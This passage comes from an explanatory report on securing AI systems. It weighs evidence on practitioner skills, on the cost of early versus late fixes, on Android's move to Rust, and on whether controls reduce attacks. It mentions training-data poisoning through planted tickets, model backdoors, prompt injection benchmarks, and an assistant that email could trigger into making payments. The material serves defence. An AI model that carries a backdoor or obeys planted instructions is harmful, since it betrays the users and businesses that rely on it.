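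Older studies had larger samples and reached broadly similar conclusions. Kakkad and colleagues summarise three of them. Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations in 2020 and found that most machine-learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure their systems. Boenisch and colleagues found low awareness among 72 practitioners, who put functionality ahead of security. Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 people in 2023 and found that a key obstacle was their lack of exposure to these attacks and to tools for dealing with them. In the same year, Grosse and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners and found that prior knowledge of machine-learning security influenced how they perceived threats.

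*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) cites research in which practitioners who knew about the risks still struggled to evaluate their own models. Others did not distinguish machine-learning security from ordinary IT security, which can lead a team to overestimate its existing protection. These findings support hiring testers with specific skills. But the studies mostly describe what people know or believe, and a survey cannot show whether a company's access rules work.

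### Are early fixes far cheaper?

Advocates of security by design often argue that a mistake costs 50 or 100 times as much to fix late as it does early. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced nearly every citation for such figures to Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* or related works, which used data from large projects in the 1970s. One later report listed nine sets of multipliers as the results of studies, including one that rose to 1,000. Only Boehm's came from actual data on multiple projects. Most of the others were fictitious examples, pen-and-paper exercises or figures with no stated source.

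Menzies and colleagues then tested the claim on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers had logged their working time in minutes and the phases in which each defect arose and was removed. The researchers divided the time spent on each removal task by the number of defects it removed.

| Phase in which the defect arose | Median minutes if removed early | Median minutes if removed late |
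|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13, in requirements review | 33, in integration testing; 24, in system testing |
| Design | 11, in design review | 14, in acceptance testing |
| Coding | 10, in code review | 16, in acceptance testing |

None of these differences was statistically significant, because repair times varied widely within each phase. The only significant increase in the study was for planning errors, which took three times as long to fix in unit testing (24 minutes) as in requirements review (8 minutes).

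The study has limits that matter for security. Its data stop before delivery, so it does not measure the cost of repairing a product that customers already use. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older studies reported steep increases even before delivery, which should have appeared in their own data. All the projects used a disciplined method with frequent reviews, and two of the four researchers worked for the organization that developed it. Most projects were small, with a median of six people and 61 days. Results may differ for large projects, and none of the findings concern trained models.

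The refund company can estimate the difference from its own figures. If staff find 60 planted tickets before training, reading them takes an hour and costs 30 euros. If they find them after release, the company retrains the model, spends ten hours on the tests and answers emails by hand for two days, which takes another 25 hours. The late repair costs 1,050 euros, or 35 times as much. If the company can restore a clean older model, it avoids the manual work and the ratio falls to ten. Most of the extra cost comes from the interruption, so a general multiplier would understate the value of a quick rollback.

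The better argument for starting early is that a later fix cannot reverse some losses. Removing the original assistant's ability to make payments might have taken about as long before launch as after it, but by the time of a later fix, a fraud group could already have taken 4,000 euros in a weekend.

### What Android shows

The strongest evidence for designing flaws out of software comes from Google's Android. A memory-safety bug lets a program read or write memory it should not touch, which can let an attacker take control of the program. The languages C and C++ permit such bugs. Google increasingly writes new code in languages that prevent most of them, including Rust, whose compiler rejects most unsafe memory use before the program can run.

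Google (2024) reported that memory-safety bugs fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. The number of these bugs also fell, so the smaller share is not just due to an increase in other kinds. Vander Stoep (2025) reported in *Rust in Android* that in 2025 the share fell below 20% for the first time.

Vander Stoep also estimates that Rust code has over 1,000 times fewer memory-safety vulnerabilities per line than C and C++ code. Google found one such bug in about five million lines of Rust, and caught it before release, while C and C++ had about 1,000 per million lines. With only one bug found, the true Rust rate could plausibly be as high as 1.1 per million lines, but that is still about 900 times lower, so chance alone does not explain the gap. A more serious doubt is that researchers have had much longer to find bugs in the older C and C++ code.

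Safer code was also faster to produce. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and developers rolled back medium and large ones about a quarter as often. Many of the same engineers wrote in both languages, but Google did not assign projects to languages at random, so some of the difference may come from the kind of work teams chose to do in Rust.

These results apply directly to the ordinary software around a model, such as the programs that read attachments or load files. They also support designs that exclude a whole class of attack, as Safetensors does for code hidden in a weights file and the redesigned refund assistant does for payments triggered by email. The results don't carry over to the weights themselves. A compiler can reject unsafe memory use because the rules for it are exact, but nobody has an exact rule for telling a poisoned ticket from a legitimate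 one, or a tool that can prove a model has no backdoor. Android's figures are therefore a reason to limit what a model can do, but they don't show that better training procedures would make the model itself as reliable as Rust code.

Android also kept its other defences. The one Rust bug would not have been exploitable on devices that use Android's hardened memory allocator, which places guard pages around large blocks of memory.

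### Do the controls reduce attacks?

No published study appears to have measured whether companies that adopt these controls suffer fewer attacks on their AI pipelines. The evidence comes mainly from laboratory tests of individual defences and from incidents such as the attacks on LiteLLM.

A rigorous comparison of companies with and without the controls would be difficult. Suppose 4% of companies without the controls suffer a successful attack each year, and the controls halve that to 2%. Researchers would need about 1,140 companies in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Companies with better logs would also notice more attacks, so the controls could appear to increase attacks. Companies that adopt the controls may also differ in other ways, such as having more money or being targeted more often.

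ENISA complained in 2021 that evaluation was not standardised, and this is still partly true. Researchers now share benchmarks such as AgentDojo for prompt injection, but adaptive attacks have shown that fixed benchmarks can be misleading. Europe is also preparing a common standard, prEN 18282. DIN, the German standards body, says in its project entry, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), that the standard will provide objective criteria for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves a given security goal. The standard was still a draft in May, when CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026) went to national members for comment.

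A single company can at least measure what each control contributes by having a tester run the same attack on two test copies, one with the control and one without. For example, if the tester plants 60 training tickets from one customer account, the limit of five per account removes 55 and probably defeats the attack. If the tester plants 60 from 12 accounts, as in the earlier drill, the limit removes none. A single pass-or-fail result would not show that the limit's effect depends on how many accounts the attacker uses.

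### The burden on small teams

A critic could object that this paperwork suits large companies and stops few attackers. A company with four technical staff has to read 13 principles, keep an inventory, write risk assessments and find independent testers, which leaves less time for repairs. LiteLLM rebuilt its release pipeline after the attack in March 2026, and attackers still got through it in October.

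ETSI argues in its May article that a European standard lowers compliance costs for businesses. That may be true for a company that would otherwise have to follow several national rules, but ETSI publishes the standard and gives no figures. The claim also hardly applies to a small firm that would otherwise have followed no standard.

Some of the most useful controls cost little. A lock file and a three-day wait would have protected LiteLLM's users in both attacks, and neither needs a committee. The refund company's two audits a year would take 32 hours and cost 2,400 euros at 75 euros an hour, compared with the 29,600 euros it spends on validation.

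The critic is right about controls that produce only documents. If a control makes no difference in the on-and-off test and no law or standard requires it, the auditor should recommend dropping it. But the copied tickets are a point in favour of checklists. The company's own requirements didn't cover them, and the auditor recognised the problem because ETSI's list did.
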